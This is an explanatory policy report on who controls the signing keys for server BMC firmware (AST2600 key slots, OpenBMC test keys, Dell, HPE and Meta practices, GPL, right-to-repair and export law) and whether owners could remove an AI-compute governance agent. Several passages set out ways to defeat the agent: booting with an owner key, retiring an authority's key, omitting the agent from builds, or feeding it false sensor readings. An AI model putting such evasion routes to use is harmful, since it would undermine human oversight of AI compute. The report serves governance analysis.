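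A buyer in this position could ask the vendor to sign the buyer's SPL or hand over a private key. Handing over the key is risky if the vendor used it for a whole product line, because the buyer could then sign firmware that other customers' BMCs would accept. The buyer could also replace the AST2600, since the old vendor's keys are in OTP memory inside the chip and a new chip comes without them. This requires swapping a card on a server with a DC-SCM and soldering on most others.

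Locking the data region is probably more dependable than filling the slots. In an unlocked region, a buyer could use the "invalid" command on the vendor's keys or try to add an entry with a number already in use. ASPEED's U-Boot tool might not prevent this, because it checks only whether the requested bits can still change. It is unclear whether the chip would accept a key added this way.

### An authority's key above the owner's

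A governing authority might try to use the retirement rule to keep its key on the machine permanently. Suppose the authority's key is in slot 5 and the owner's is in slot 2. Firmware signed by the owner boots with key 2, so it can't retire key 5.

If slot 6 is free and the data region is unlocked, the owner can get around this by installing a second key of its own as key 6, booting with it, and then retiring key 5. To prevent this, the authority would need slot 7 or a locked data region. Having both would be safer, because a locked region also blocks the "invalid" command.

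A key that the owner can't remove would still not keep the authority's software on the machine if the chip accepts an SPL signed with any one of its keys. The available evidence indicates that it does. Engel's design for IBM describes the AST2600 as trying the production key and then, if available, the development key. That order makes sense only if one matching key is enough. ASPEED's tool also reads a single number from the chip for the key that it booted with. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from a customer's design and a programming tool and not from the boot code itself, but the two fit together. For an SPL with hash h and signature s, the chip's rule appears to be:

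run the SPL only if Verify(pkᵢ, h, s) = true for at least one unretired key i

The owner can therefore build firmware without the governance agent, sign it with key 2 and install it. The chip accepts it, and the authority's key remains valid but unused.

Alternative keys protect access to the machine but don't ensure that any particular software is present. Each additional key lets the chip run more images and blocks none. The agent is guaranteed to be present only if every holder of an unretired key refuses to sign firmware without it, and the owner is the holder least likely to refuse. The authority's key does guarantee that the authority's firmware will start if someone installs it, which helps with recovering a machine but not much with supervising an unwilling owner.

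The authority could also use the retirement rule against the owner. If the owner ever boots firmware signed with key 5, that firmware can retire key 2, leaving the owner unable to start its own images. An owner who agreed to host an authority's key would be wise to lock the retirement field first. Schemes that require both parties to sign the same image avoid this problem, but the AST2600 doesn't appear to offer that for its root keys.

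### IBM's replaceable second-layer key

Engel's design optionally lets a new owner take over most of the firmware without changing OTP memory. The root key stays fixed, so the vendor continues to sign the SPL. The second-layer key, which the SPL uses to check U-Boot, moves from the SPL image to an EEPROM, a small memory chip that can be rewritten many times.

The EEPROM accepts changes only when someone has set the security jumper on the board. To take over, a new owner would:

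1. set the jumper and write its own public key to the EEPROM
2. put the jumper back, which makes the EEPROM read-only again
3. install a U-Boot and kernel package signed with its own keys.

At the next start-up, the vendor's SPL reads the owner's key from the EEPROM and uses it to check U-Boot. The other checks work as before. If the owner later sells the server, the buyer can repeat the process, because it doesn't use up any slots.

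Engel requires wiring that lets the BMC read the jumper's position but not drive the signal, so that malicious firmware can't fake the presence of someone at the machine. The drawback is that a company with thousands of servers has to send someone to each one.

The feature was useful to IBM's engineers as well as to customers. Under Engel's plan, every server that IBM ships has production keys in both the OTP memory and the EEPROM. An engineer who needs to debug a server can set the jumper, put a development key in the EEPROM, and later restore the production key. Engel considered using Google's Titan, a separate security chip, as the root of trust, but chose the AST2600's built-in checks to avoid adding hardware.

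The owner never gains control of the SPL, and Engel says the design does not allow changes to the keys that verify it. If the SPL has a security flaw, the owner must wait for the vendor to sign a fix. The arrangement also relies on the vendor's SPL continuing to read the EEPROM. A later version could ignore the EEPROM and accept only the vendor's U-Boot, although the owner could decline to install that version. An introduction published with the design in 2024 says that IBM's Power10 team implemented it, but does not say whether those servers have the replaceable key.

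On a server with this feature, the owner can replace U-Boot, the kernel and the main file system, along with any governance agent installed there. Engel requires the SPL to record the second-layer key in a TPM whenever the feature is in use, so a remote party could at least detect that the key had changed.

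## Who builds and signs BMC firmware in practice

Before a server ships, the vendor usually decides whether its AST2600 will let a new owner take over the firmware or permanently prevent it. IBM's *Ownership and control of firmware in Open Compute Project devices* explains that servers with secure boot arrive with default firmware and a set of keys, typically the manufacturer's. The initial configuration also determines whether another party may take over, either in person or through an authenticated remote service.

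Few companies publish what they chose, but many describe how they build and install firmware, and those descriptions are often enough to work out who could remove a governance agent.

### From source code to a fleet of servers

To build OpenBMC, an engineer downloads the source code, names a target machine and runs a build command. The build combines the project's shared code with a board-specific layer, a set of files that describe one board's hardware and select the software it needs.

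The best-documented route from there to a working server belongs to Canopy, an open-source distribution of OpenBMC for HPE's ProLiant Gen11 servers. As Canopy (2026) describes on its blog, each proposed change goes through these steps:

1. An automated job builds the image and signs it with a key that the job supplies.
2. The job joins the image to a bootblock, a small binary that runs first on HPE's BMC chip, and stops if the result isn't exactly 32 MB.
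3. A test rig switches off a real server, loads the image into a device that imitates its flash chip, and switches the server on again.
4. The rig waits up to ten minutes for the BMC to start, then runs 13 tests. One of them checks that 24 services have started, including those for sensors and power control.

Supplying the private key to the build job is convenient, but anyone who controls the build machine could copy it. A company can instead build an unsigned image and send it to a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs data without releasing the private key. Miller (2020), in *Remove default private image signing key from openbmc*, quotes minutes in which OpenBMC's developers discussed this arrangement. They noted that the BMC's main file system has to contain the public key for checking updates. The builder therefore needs the public key before the HSM signs anything.

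An administrator or a script then uploads the signed package to each BMC in the fleet over the network. The BMC checks the signature and runs the new firmware after a restart. AMI's *Inside the Inaugural OpenBMC Meetup* (2026) reports that Meta deploys OpenBMC every week, straight from the project's main development branch. AMI, a firmware supplier, hosted the meetup with Meta in May 2026.

A governance agent would be added at the start of this process, as one more program on the list for a board's image. Whoever edits the list can remove the agent, and the later steps would still work. A test could check that the agent is running, as Canopy's test does for its 24 services, but the builder usually writes the tests too. The signer is better placed to require the agent, provided that it is independent of the builder and inspects what it signs, because an HSM on its own signs whatever an authorised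 user sends it.

Adding the agent to the shared OpenBMC code would not put it on every server either. AMI counts more than 15 active forks (separately maintained versions), mostly run by chip makers and hardware companies, and offers its own tested distribution as a remedy. The agent might therefore have to pass from the project to a chip maker's fork, then to a firmware supplier and a server vendor. Any of them could leave it out, as could an owner that builds its own image.

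### Keys that anyone can use

Signing restricts who can supply firmware only if the private key is secret. OpenBMC deliberately publishes some private keys for testing, so that any developer can build an image that passes the signature checks on a test board. Engel describes IBM's development key as a well-known key pair for use while writing firmware.

The danger is that a product ships still trusting such a key, as can happen with the default key for signing updates. In April 2020 OpenBMC's security group discussed removing that default key. According to the minutes that Miller quotes, the leading idea was to keep the private key in the source code but turn off the build step that uses it, so people who built OpenBMC would get an unsigned image. The group hoped that anyone who turned signing back on would see instructions to use their own key. The minutes record no final decision.

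The project published another key about a year later, when Kiwi (2021) added a 4,096-bit RSA key to *meta-aspeed* for signing the kernel package that U-Boot checks at start-up. Kiwi labelled the key insecure.

This second key could do more damage than the first if it reached a production server. Suppose a vendor keeps its root private key in an HSM and signs the SPL and U-Boot properly, but leaves the published kernel key inside U-Boot. Even with secure boot on, anyone who has downloaded OpenBMC could sign a new kernel package that U-Boot will accept, and so start a different main file system. The owner could remove a governance agent this way without asking the vendor, and an intruder able to write to the flash could do the same.

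To detect this, a regulator would need to know which public keys the vendor's SPL and U-Boot contain, as well as who holds the root key. Checking for OpenBMC's published keys should be easy because an inspector can download them too, but there is no public count of servers that still trust them.

### Server vendors that sign their own firmware

Supermicro lists signed BMC images as a feature of its whole range. It lists a hardware root of trust only for boards with the AST2600, which it began using in its X12 and H12 generations. Supermicro presumably holds the root keys for these boards, but its feature list doesn't name the holder or mention any way for a buyer to install another key.

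Outsiders with enough patience have been able to replace the firmware on Supermicro's older boards. 3mdeb's *ZarhusBMC* (2025) describes an engineer's port of OpenBMC to the X11SSH, a board from a generation without the hardware root of trust. OpenBMC already contained files for a similar Supermicro board, but its automated tests didn't cover that board, so nobody could be sure the files worked. The engineer did most of the work alone and learned only late in the project that another group, HardenedVault, had already run OpenBMC on the same model. The main obstacle was supporting the hardware. On a newer board with secure boot enabled, the finished firmware would also need a signature from the holder of an accepted key.

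Dell offers OpenBMC without giving up control of the firmware. Its standard management firmware is iDRAC, but for cloud companies that wanted the same management software on servers from several vendors, it introduced Open Server Manager, its own build of OpenBMC, on selected PowerEdge models. According to Dell's *Enabling Open Embedded Systems Management on PowerEdge Servers*, Dell signs the complete image and installs it at the factory, and the chip's root of trust allows only Dell's version of OpenBMC to run. Buyers can read OpenBMC's source code but can't run a modified build on the server.

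Dell's *Open Server Manager Solution Brief* (2024) adds that Dell by default disables the root shell, the unrestricted command line that an administrator could use to stop a service. If Dell added a governance agent to both iDRAC and Open Server Manager, a buyer could switch between them but would have no documented way to install a third image that lacks the agent.

### Switching a Dell server to OpenBMC and back

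Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article last changed in September 2025, gives the steps for the R670 and R770 CSP Edition servers. The factory must have enabled Open Server Manager, and the server needs a licence, which lasts for the server's life. To move from iDRAC to Open Server Manager, an administrator:

1. checks that the licence is present and installs compatible versions of iDRAC, the host's start-up firmware (BIOS) and the board's programmable-logic firmware
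2. uploads Dell's Open Server Manager package through iDRAC's web page, a management script or the host's operating system
3. power-cycles the server and waits about two minutes for the BMC to answer at its network address.

The change is reversible. To return to iDRAC, the administrator first updates Open Server Manager to version 3.0.2, because 3.0.0 and 3.0.1 can't convert back, and then uploads and activates the iDRAC package. The conversion keeps BIOS settings but not BMC settings such as user accounts and network addresses, so the administrator has to save those beforehand and enter them again.

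Buyers of Open Server Manager keep Dell's standard support and warranty, and the firmware can export its logs in the format that Dell's support staff use. But they lose the embedded diagnostics that other PowerEdge servers can run before the operating system starts, according to Dell's *Open Server Manager*, an index of support articles. Open Server Manager updates the BIOS, backplane, power supplies and BMC, but other devices need separate tools.

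Dell's *Open Server Manager built on OpenBMC™ 3.0.2 Release Notes* declare the product end-of-life and recommend converting to iDRAC10. Because Dell holds the signing key, its customers can't continue with their own OpenBMC build on the same servers.

### HPE's transfer of ownership

HPE similarly began by designing its silicon root of trust so that only HPE's firmware could run, according to the documentation for HPE hardware in OpenBMC. An early OpenBMC port therefore ran only on a modified server or on OSFCI, HPE's remote test platform.

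OSFC's *Open firmware on your infrastructure, not only for hyperscalers*, a conference talk summary, describes work by HPE and the advertising company Criteo to run open firmware on ordinary servers. Criteo had more than 40,000 servers and regularly had firmware problems it couldn't fix itself.

HPE now lets buyers get OpenBMC on selected ProLiant servers. HPE's *OpenBMC* advertises preconfigured servers in as little as 14 days and invites interested companies to contact HPE's experts. The offer is aimed at companies with engineers who can maintain and compile OpenBMC, a dedicated security officer, and the ability to manage digital signing.

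Canopy's build instructions refer to a process called Transfer of Ownership, which involves a key pair. After the transfer, the buyer signs each OpenBMC image with the pair's private key, combines it with the bootblock for the server model, and installs it. The buyer can then change or remove any program in the OpenBMC part of the firmware, including a governance agent, without HPE's signature.

HPE has not published the commands that carry out the transfer or said whether the transfer replaces the root key. Canopy's users select a ready-made bootblock binary instead of compiling it, which suggests that HPE may keep control of the first stage and let the buyer's key verify what follows. That would resemble IBM's replaceable second-layer key. However, it is not public who signs the bootblock or whether a buyer could replace it.

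HPE promises that customers can "easily switch back" to iLO, its own management firmware, but doesn't give the steps. If the promise holds, either the server still accepts HPE's signature after the transfer or HPE has a way to undo the transfer. In the first case, the owner would not have exclusive control, because HPE-signed firmware could still start on its machines.

HPE's page does not list the support a buyer gives up. The buyer clearly takes on building, updating and securing the firmware, and may lack some of iLO's functions for a while. In March 2026 Canopy could control fans and power and read most sensors on more than 12 Gen11 models, but it could not yet show the host's screen remotely or update the host's BIOS from the BMC. By April its tests covered the remote screen. Its developers described the April release as suitable for evaluation and planned a full release for June.

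Canopy has a similar development-key problem. If the builder supplies no private key, the build signs the image with a default key for OSFCI. A shared key makes sense on that platform, where users can reserve physical Gen11 servers through Canopy's *osfci-cli* tool. A company that used the same key on its own fleet would be trusting everyone else who can build Canopy, because they could sign images with it too.

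### Companies that build firmware for their own fleets

Meta has the strongest documented control over its BMC firmware. It installs a new build every week, so it cannot realistically wait for server vendors to approve each one. Its BMCs must therefore either trust a key that Meta can use or not enforce signatures, and in both cases Meta decides what runs. It is not public who holds the root private keys, and it is unclear whether the weekly builds cover every AI server that Meta owns.

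The evidence about Microsoft is less direct. At the May 2026 meeting its engineers described a fleet of millions of servers across hundreds of platforms, with processors from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft itself. Most of these servers have one or more BMCs. The engineers wanted to deliver security fixes quickly, which is easier for a company that can build and sign its own firmware. But AMI doesn't report how many of the servers run OpenBMC, who signs their images or who holds the root keys.

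Google's gBMC build files, which include optional SPL signing, are good evidence that Google can build and sign BMC firmware. They are weaker evidence about which firmware its production servers accept, since Google has not disclosed those servers' root keys.

Cloudflare, for example, buys its servers from original design manufacturers (ODMs), which design and build hardware for other companies. Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) describes how the company's engineers added GPUs to existing servers without waiting for the ODMs to change the firmware. At first the GPUs went above 95°C under full load. Adding a fan lowered the temperature to about 65°C with the fans at full speed, and the engineers then tuned OpenBMC's fan control so that the fans could run more slowly.

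To do this, they needed the BMC to read the GPU's temperature. They traced the wiring in the ODM's diagrams, found the sensor's address, and added a short configuration entry with that address and the temperatures that should trigger an alert. OpenBMC then reported the GPU's temperature alongside the readings from the server's other sensors.

A governance agent might depend on this kind of entry. An owner as free to change its firmware as Cloudflare could leave the agent in place and point it at a different sensor, or change the driver that interprets the signal. The agent would keep running but send false readings.

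Cloudflare does not disclose who holds its root keys or whether its servers enforced secure boot. Its account covers servers in many locations that answer requests to AI models, so it provides little evidence about who controls the firmware in large training clusters.

### NVIDIA's AI systems

NVIDIA's firmware matters most for the newest clusters, and the arrangements for its signing keys are among the least documented. NVIDIA could use the shared image that Singh describes to add an agent to a whole product family in one release. Singh does not say who signs that image, and there appears to be no public description of how buyers could install their own root key.

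Ed Tanous of NVIDIA told the May 2026 meeting that one GB200 rack runs about 60 different OpenBMC implementations. It is unclear from AMI's report of the remark whether he meant 60 distinct builds or 60 controllers running fewer builds. Either way, such a rack has many places where an agent might run, and perhaps firmware from more than one company. An agent on one server's BMC might not see the power supplies or network switches. An owner that can't replace the firmware on the GPU boards might still be able to replace it elsewhere in the rack.

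Tanous's remark is also the closest thing to a figure for OpenBMC's use in AI hardware, since nobody appears to have published an estimate of its share of AI servers for 2025 or 2026. The "millions of nodes" reported for OpenBMC include ordinary servers, and Microsoft's fleet size includes machines regardless of which BMC firmware they run.

### Which cluster owners already have control

| Company | Who builds the BMC firmware | Who holds the root private key | Can the buyer install its own key? |
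|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Supermicro | Not public; presumably Supermicro | Not public |
| Dell | Dell, including its OpenBMC version | Dell, judging by its description of the root of trust | No documented way |
| HPE | HPE, or the buyer after a transfer | Not public; possibly HPE even after a transfer | Yes, on selected servers, though perhaps not as the root key |
| Meta | Meta | Not public | Not public, but Meta already installs its own builds |
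| Microsoft | Not public for the whole fleet | Not public | Not public |
| Google | Google, for gBMC | Not public | Not public |
| Cloudflare | Cloudflare, on the servers it described | Not public | Not public, but Cloudflare already installs its own builds |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Not public | Not public |

Of the companies with very large AI clusters, only Meta has a public record that clearly shows it choosing its own BMC firmware. Google and Microsoft probably have similar control over the servers they design, given their engineering resources and their involvement in OpenBMC. That control may not extend to racks that any of the three buys from NVIDIA.

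A company that buys standard Dell or Supermicro servers probably can't replace the firmware on current models without the vendor's help. HPE's customers can, but only if they arrange a transfer and have the staff to maintain the replacement firmware.

A rule requiring server vendors to include a governance agent would therefore work best on companies that buy finished servers and don't change the firmware. It would be least effective on companies like Meta, which run some of the largest clusters and can build a firmware image without the agent in time for the next weekly update.

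## Why owners claim the right to replace BMC firmware

Companies that build their own BMC firmware do so for practical reasons unrelated to AI regulation. A rule that removed owners' control of the firmware would override those reasons, and in some places might conflict with laws that protect repair.

Patrick Williams, the OpenBMC developer Mauery was replying to in November 2020, gave four reasons for wanting to move a server's trusted keys from one party to another. His company added changes that suited only its own deployment process, trusted its own signing more than its suppliers', wanted old servers to be usable by somebody else, and needed to install security fixes without the supplier's involvement. Williams wanted secure boot to stay on under a different key, and he doubted that most companies would want to turn it off.

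### Waiting for someone else's fix

A flaw in a BMC can be more serious than one in an ordinary program. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise*, a news report from August 2026, explains that an intruder in the BMC may survive a reinstallation of the host's operating system. Security software on the host may not detect the intruder.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package from AMI that is widely used in data centres, including on some NVIDIA systems. The company's security researchers wrote working exploits for nine of them. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware also lacked several memory-error protections that NVIDIA considers standard in modern systems.

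AMI patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers. Owners can install such a fix only after AMI corrects its code and the server vendor builds and signs a new image. NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices so that its customers could act while AMI's formal notices went through the usual process.

An owner with a signing key that the BMC accepts could skip the vendor's step, but could skip AMI's only with the source code as well. NVIDIA's researchers worked from a firmware image without the source, so a signing key alone would have helped them little. The right to replace the keys is therefore most useful to owners that run OpenBMC or another build they can change.

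How long owners wait for fixes is less clear, because neither NVIDIA nor InfoQ gives dates for individual fixes. InfoQ also gives the number of exposed servers only as "thousands". The longest delay on record is for a weakness that researchers identified in 2013 and NVIDIA's team later found still present. It is in IPMI 2.0, an old standard for managing servers remotely, so a vendor can't patch it without affecting customers who use the standard, but an owner that builds its own firmware could leave IPMI out.

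InfoQ also blames weak passwords and BMCs reachable from the internet, which are mostly owners' mistakes and can be corrected without new firmware. The evidence shows that BMC flaws are numerous and serious, but the claim that vendors are slow to fix them is based mainly on the experience of engineers like Williams.

### Resale, abandoned products and audit

Williams wrote that a server without a way to change its keys becomes "a paperweight" when it leaves the data centre. If Williams's company sold a server that accepted only the company's own key, the buyer would be just as locked out as if the key were the vendor's. An owner that takes control of a server therefore also needs a way to give it up.

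Vendors also stop supporting products while the hardware still works. Dell ended Open Server Manager but let customers convert to iDRAC. If a vendor went bankrupt, there might be nobody left to sign a fix.

Independent auditing is a weaker reason for re-keying, because an auditor only needs to read the firmware. NVIDIA's researchers audited AMI's package without being able to change it at the source. Re-keying becomes useful if the audit finds a problem, because an owner who can sign firmware can remove the faulty component immediately.

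In 2018, IBM proposed a way to hand over control of a device's firmware. The device stores the identities of its current and previous firmware owners, the designated successor, and a setting that determines whether the previous owner can take the device back. To sell the device, the current firmware owner signs a certificate that names the buyer, and the device rejects anyone else. The records fit in less than 6 kilobytes. This works for an orderly sale, but if a vendor goes bankrupt while it still holds the key, it may not be there to sign the certificate. A physical jumper like the one in Engel's design works without the previous owner's cooperation.

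IBM's paper is not an official standard. Lagar Cavilla (2022), in *Setting the Security Standard*, lists it as a community contribution, separately from the Open Compute Project's own papers. The project's own position is in the Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, which covers BMC firmware explicitly. It requires that:

- secure boot permit a complete transfer of ownership, for example by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's
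- manufacturers keep no master unlock keys, back doors or recovery keys
- devices have a way to revoke or replace the keys that verify firmware.

It also recommends that devices have room for more than one root key. An AST2600 whose vendor has filled or locked the key memory would not meet the first requirement.

The Open Compute Project's *Open Platform Firmware* describes a related goal, that owners should "own their firmware" and be able to change and share it. The project announced that from March 2021 servers would have to support this to earn its badge. Its checklist for firmware reviews includes a description of the ownership model and a tool that lets users modify the firmware. These rules are voluntary, so a vendor can sell locked servers without the badge. They also reflect the interests of large customers. A Microsoft engineer edited the secure boot paper, and its contributors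 included people from Google, Facebook and Intel.

### The case for leaving the keys with the vendor

The main argument against owner control is that many owners would guard their keys badly. Williams once saw an original design manufacturer keep production signing keys on developers' laptops and use the same keys to sign debug images. He gave this as a reason not to trust suppliers, but if a server manufacturer can be this careless, so can a company that only uses servers.

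Giving each owner its own key doesn't necessarily reduce the number of servers that leaked keys are expected to expose. If a vendor's key covers N servers and leaks in a given year with probability p, the expected number of exposed servers is pN. If each owner has its own key, and each key leaks with probability q, the expected number is qN. Each leak affects fewer servers, but the expected total falls only if q < p, meaning that owners protect their keys better than the vendor does. A large cloud company might do so, but a hospital with ten servers probably wouldn't, and locking its servers to the vendor's key gives it verified firmware without the expense of a signing operation.

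An attacker can also use the mechanism for changing keys to take control of a server. IBM describes the central problem as stopping an attacker from becoming the firmware owner, because the device would then accept the attacker's firmware. NVIDIA's researchers gained full control of a BMC through flaws in its firmware. An intruder with that much control might be able to take over the firmware on an AST2600 the same way a buyer would, if the chip has a free, unlocked key slot above the owner's. A vendor can prevent this by locking the memory at the factory.

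The same thing could happen before the server is delivered. IBM warns that attackers can put their own keys into genuine hardware, which may then report that it is running legitimate firmware. Buyers of used servers have reason to worry about this, and a permanent vendor lock would help protect them.

The Open Compute Project's secure boot paper recommends designing key changes so that an attacker who exploits a firmware flaw can't program a new key and revoke the current one. IBM's signed handover and Engel's jumper are two ways to do this.

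Most of these objections support selling servers locked by default, but they don't show that an owner with a competent signing team should be unable to unlock them. The risk of theft is a stronger objection because it affects every owner of a server with changeable keys, including those who never change them. A jumper limits this risk to people who can physically reach the machine.

### Whether the GPL gives a right to run modified firmware

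Much of OpenBMC's software is open source. The Linux kernel and U-Boot use version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a program to make its source code available and lets recipients modify it. That does not settle whether a vendor that ships this code must also let the buyer run a modified version on the server.

Deepak Kodihalli raised the GPL argument in the 2020 thread that Mauery later joined. Lawyers at Kodihalli's company believed that the GPL, including version 2, gives users a right to boot the code they modify, and that secure boot would take that right away. They pointed to clause 6, which forbids further restrictions on recipients' rights.

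Williams disagreed, arguing that version 2 grants rights to copy, distribute and modify the program, but not to run it on a particular device. He gave the example of TiVo, whose devices caused a long argument over whether a manufacturer could use GPL software while blocking modified versions. Williams thought blocking them went against the spirit of the licence but not its wording. The Free Software Foundation responded by writing version 3 rather than suing, which he took as a sign that it had no case under version 2.

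Version 3 addresses locked devices by requiring manufacturers, in some cases, to supply "installation information", which can include signing keys. But Jonathan Doman, a colleague of Mauery at Intel, pointed out that this requirement covers only "User Products", meaning products for personal, family or household purposes, or for incorporation into a dwelling.

A rack server full of AI accelerators is almost certainly not a User Product. Companies buy it for a data centre, and few homes could power or cool it. A small server for home offices would be harder to classify, but it has little relevance to AI governance.

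Even a broader definition might not help owners much. Most of OpenBMC's own code uses the Apache licence, which doesn't stop manufacturers from locking devices. Williams wasn't sure whether the default image contained any software available only under version 3, and he asked whether the project should exclude such software in future.

Williams and Doman both said they were not lawyers, and none of the messages cited a court ruling. Still, Williams's reading fits the history better, since version 3 would hardly have needed its new rule if version 2 already required the keys. The GPL gives a server owner the source code for much of a replacement image, but probably not a key that the BMC will accept.

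### Repair laws and their exemptions

A right to modify a server does not oblige the vendor to help. If the server has a free, unlocked key slot, the owner can make the change alone as long as the law does not forbid it. If the vendor has locked the key memory, the owner needs the vendor's help or a replacement chip, which a right to modify the server does not provide.

State right-to-repair laws can require manufacturers to help owners repair their equipment. Nine US states had such laws by early 2026, and Colorado's goes furthest for data centres. In Colorado, manufacturers of covered products may not withhold repair information, parts or equipment, or insist on doing the repairs themselves, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026). The state extended the law to digital electronic equipment on 1 January 2026. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* lists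 the law's exemptions, which include motor vehicles, most medical devices and game consoles, but not servers.

A bill introduced the same year, SB 26-090, would exempt information technology equipment intended for use in critical infrastructure from the state's right-to-repair law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026). Supporters told legislators that Colorado was the only state whose law covered such equipment, and that giving out repair information and tools could help attackers. In *'Right to repair' makes sense for Colorado consumers*, Bresee (2026) argued on behalf of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association that a targeted exemption would avoid risks to essential systems without weakening consumers' rights. Cisco, which sells networking equipment, also supported the bill at a hearing recorded by the Colorado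 General Assembly.

Opponents said the exemption was far from targeted. Consumer Reports (2026) noted that data centres, power plants and government offices buy many of the same laptops, servers and networking products as everyone else, so the exemption could cover those products too. It also argued that limiting repairs would make infrastructure less resilient. In SecuRepairs' *Open letter to Colorado senators*, security experts similarly warned that the bill would deny businesses a competitive market for repairing servers, routers and firewalls.

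If the exemption became law, AI servers in Colorado would probably lose most of their protection, because a vendor could say it intended them for critical infrastructure. Without the exemption, owners would have a claim to repair information and parts, but not necessarily to re-keying. Repair usually means making a product work again, and a vendor could do that for a broken BMC by supplying its own signed image. An owner might argue that an unfixed security flaw is a defect and that the means to install a fix is a repair tool. That argument would be strongest if the vendor had stopped issuing updates.

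Congress has also considered giving the armed forces a right to repair their own equipment, though this would do little for a commercial data centre. Both the House and Senate versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 contained such provisions, but the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major reforms would survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

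### Digital locks and European update duties

Section 1201 of US copyright law separately prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include firmware. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The set adopted in October 2024 covers good-faith security research and the repair of devices designed mainly for consumers. Repair advocates had also asked for an exemption covering commercial equipment, including business IT, but the Librarian granted it only for certain food-preparation equipment.

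No exemption clearly covers breaking the lock on a data-centre BMC to install different firmware. But re-keying doesn't always involve breaking a lock. An owner who uses the chip's own command to add a key to a free slot is probably not bypassing anything. Disturbing the supply voltage to make the chip skip a signature check is much more likely to count as bypassing a lock. The exemptions also only lift the ban on breaking locks, and don't oblige the vendor to unlock the device or supply a key.

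The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, mainly sets duties for manufacturers. From 11 September 2026, they must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. For products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, they must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

The act's update duties partly answer the complaint about abandoned firmware, but most of the servers now running went on sale too early to be covered. The act also does not require a manufacturer to accept the owner's key. It requires manufacturers to protect programs against changes "not authorised by the user", which is hard to read as a ban on changes that the user wants. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it can take on the manufacturer's duties, so a reseller that installs its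 own BMC firmware may have more obligations than an owner that does so for its own use.

### Whether contracts or export rules could forbid re-keying

A sales contract can bar the buyer from changing the firmware, unless a repair law overrides it. NVIDIA already uses its commercial relationships for export compliance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. A seller could similarly enforce a ban on re-keying by ending support or refusing further sales. However, a contract generally doesn't bind a later buyer who never agreed to it, and it doesn't stop the BMC from accepting a new key.

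Export licences could have more force. The US Commerce Department could make a licence for AI servers conditional on the BMC keeping approved firmware, though there appears to be no public example of this. Such a condition would apply only to equipment that needs a licence, so it wouldn't affect an American company that trains models in the United States.

On 28 June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the Chip Security Act, a bill intended to stop the smuggling of AI chips, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would make Commerce require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them illegally. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware or software, but inspections or regular declarations by a trusted company could also qualify.

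The bill does not mention re-keying, but it would matter to owners who replace BMC firmware if a vendor met the bill's requirement with a location check in that firmware. Replacing the firmware might remove the check, and Commerce could then treat the change as tampering.

Successive drafts have weakened the duty to report tampering. A text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) required export-licence holders to promptly report credible evidence of tampering. The March 2026 committee version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), required Commerce to include a reporting duty in its final rule. Under the June text, Commerce "may" include one. None of these passages forbids owners to change firmware, but breaking any regulation made under the June version would count as a violation of export-control law.

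Huizenga's text also contains limits that favour owners. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes for location checks, or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. An owner could argue that a firmware lock is such a mechanism if it delays urgent fixes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* had raised a similar concern about an earlier version. The June text also excludes chips inside the United States, so it does not cover domestic training clusters.

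Commerce could later require stronger protection against tampering. The bill would give it up to two years to assess possible improvements, including ways to prevent tampering, and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, such a requirement might not come until December 2030.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 3 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved it on 26 March. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill included it, and lawmakers were still circulating revised wording at the end of that month. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's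 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures under discussion would pass.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If manufacturers put that check in BMC firmware, the government would have a much stronger reason to restrict re-keying than under the current bill.

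## What happens to a governance agent under each key arrangement

The law does not yet settle whether an owner may remove a governance agent from its servers. For now, whether the agent stays depends mostly on whose signature the BMC requires and how hard the BMC is to replace. It also depends on the owner, since some would lose the agent by accident during routine updates and others would remove it on purpose.

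### Three ways to lose an agent

A governance agent may be missing from the firmware image, present but not running, or running without something it needs, such as accurate power readings or a way to send its reports.

A signature can ensure that the agent is present if the signature covers the part of flash memory that holds the agent and the signer refuses to approve any image without the agent. This protection depends on the signer, who can leave the agent out by mistake or on request.

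A signature gives less protection against the agent being present but not running. It can cover the instruction that starts the agent, so nobody can delete that instruction without invalidating the image. But it does nothing if an administrator later stops the agent or the agent crashes.

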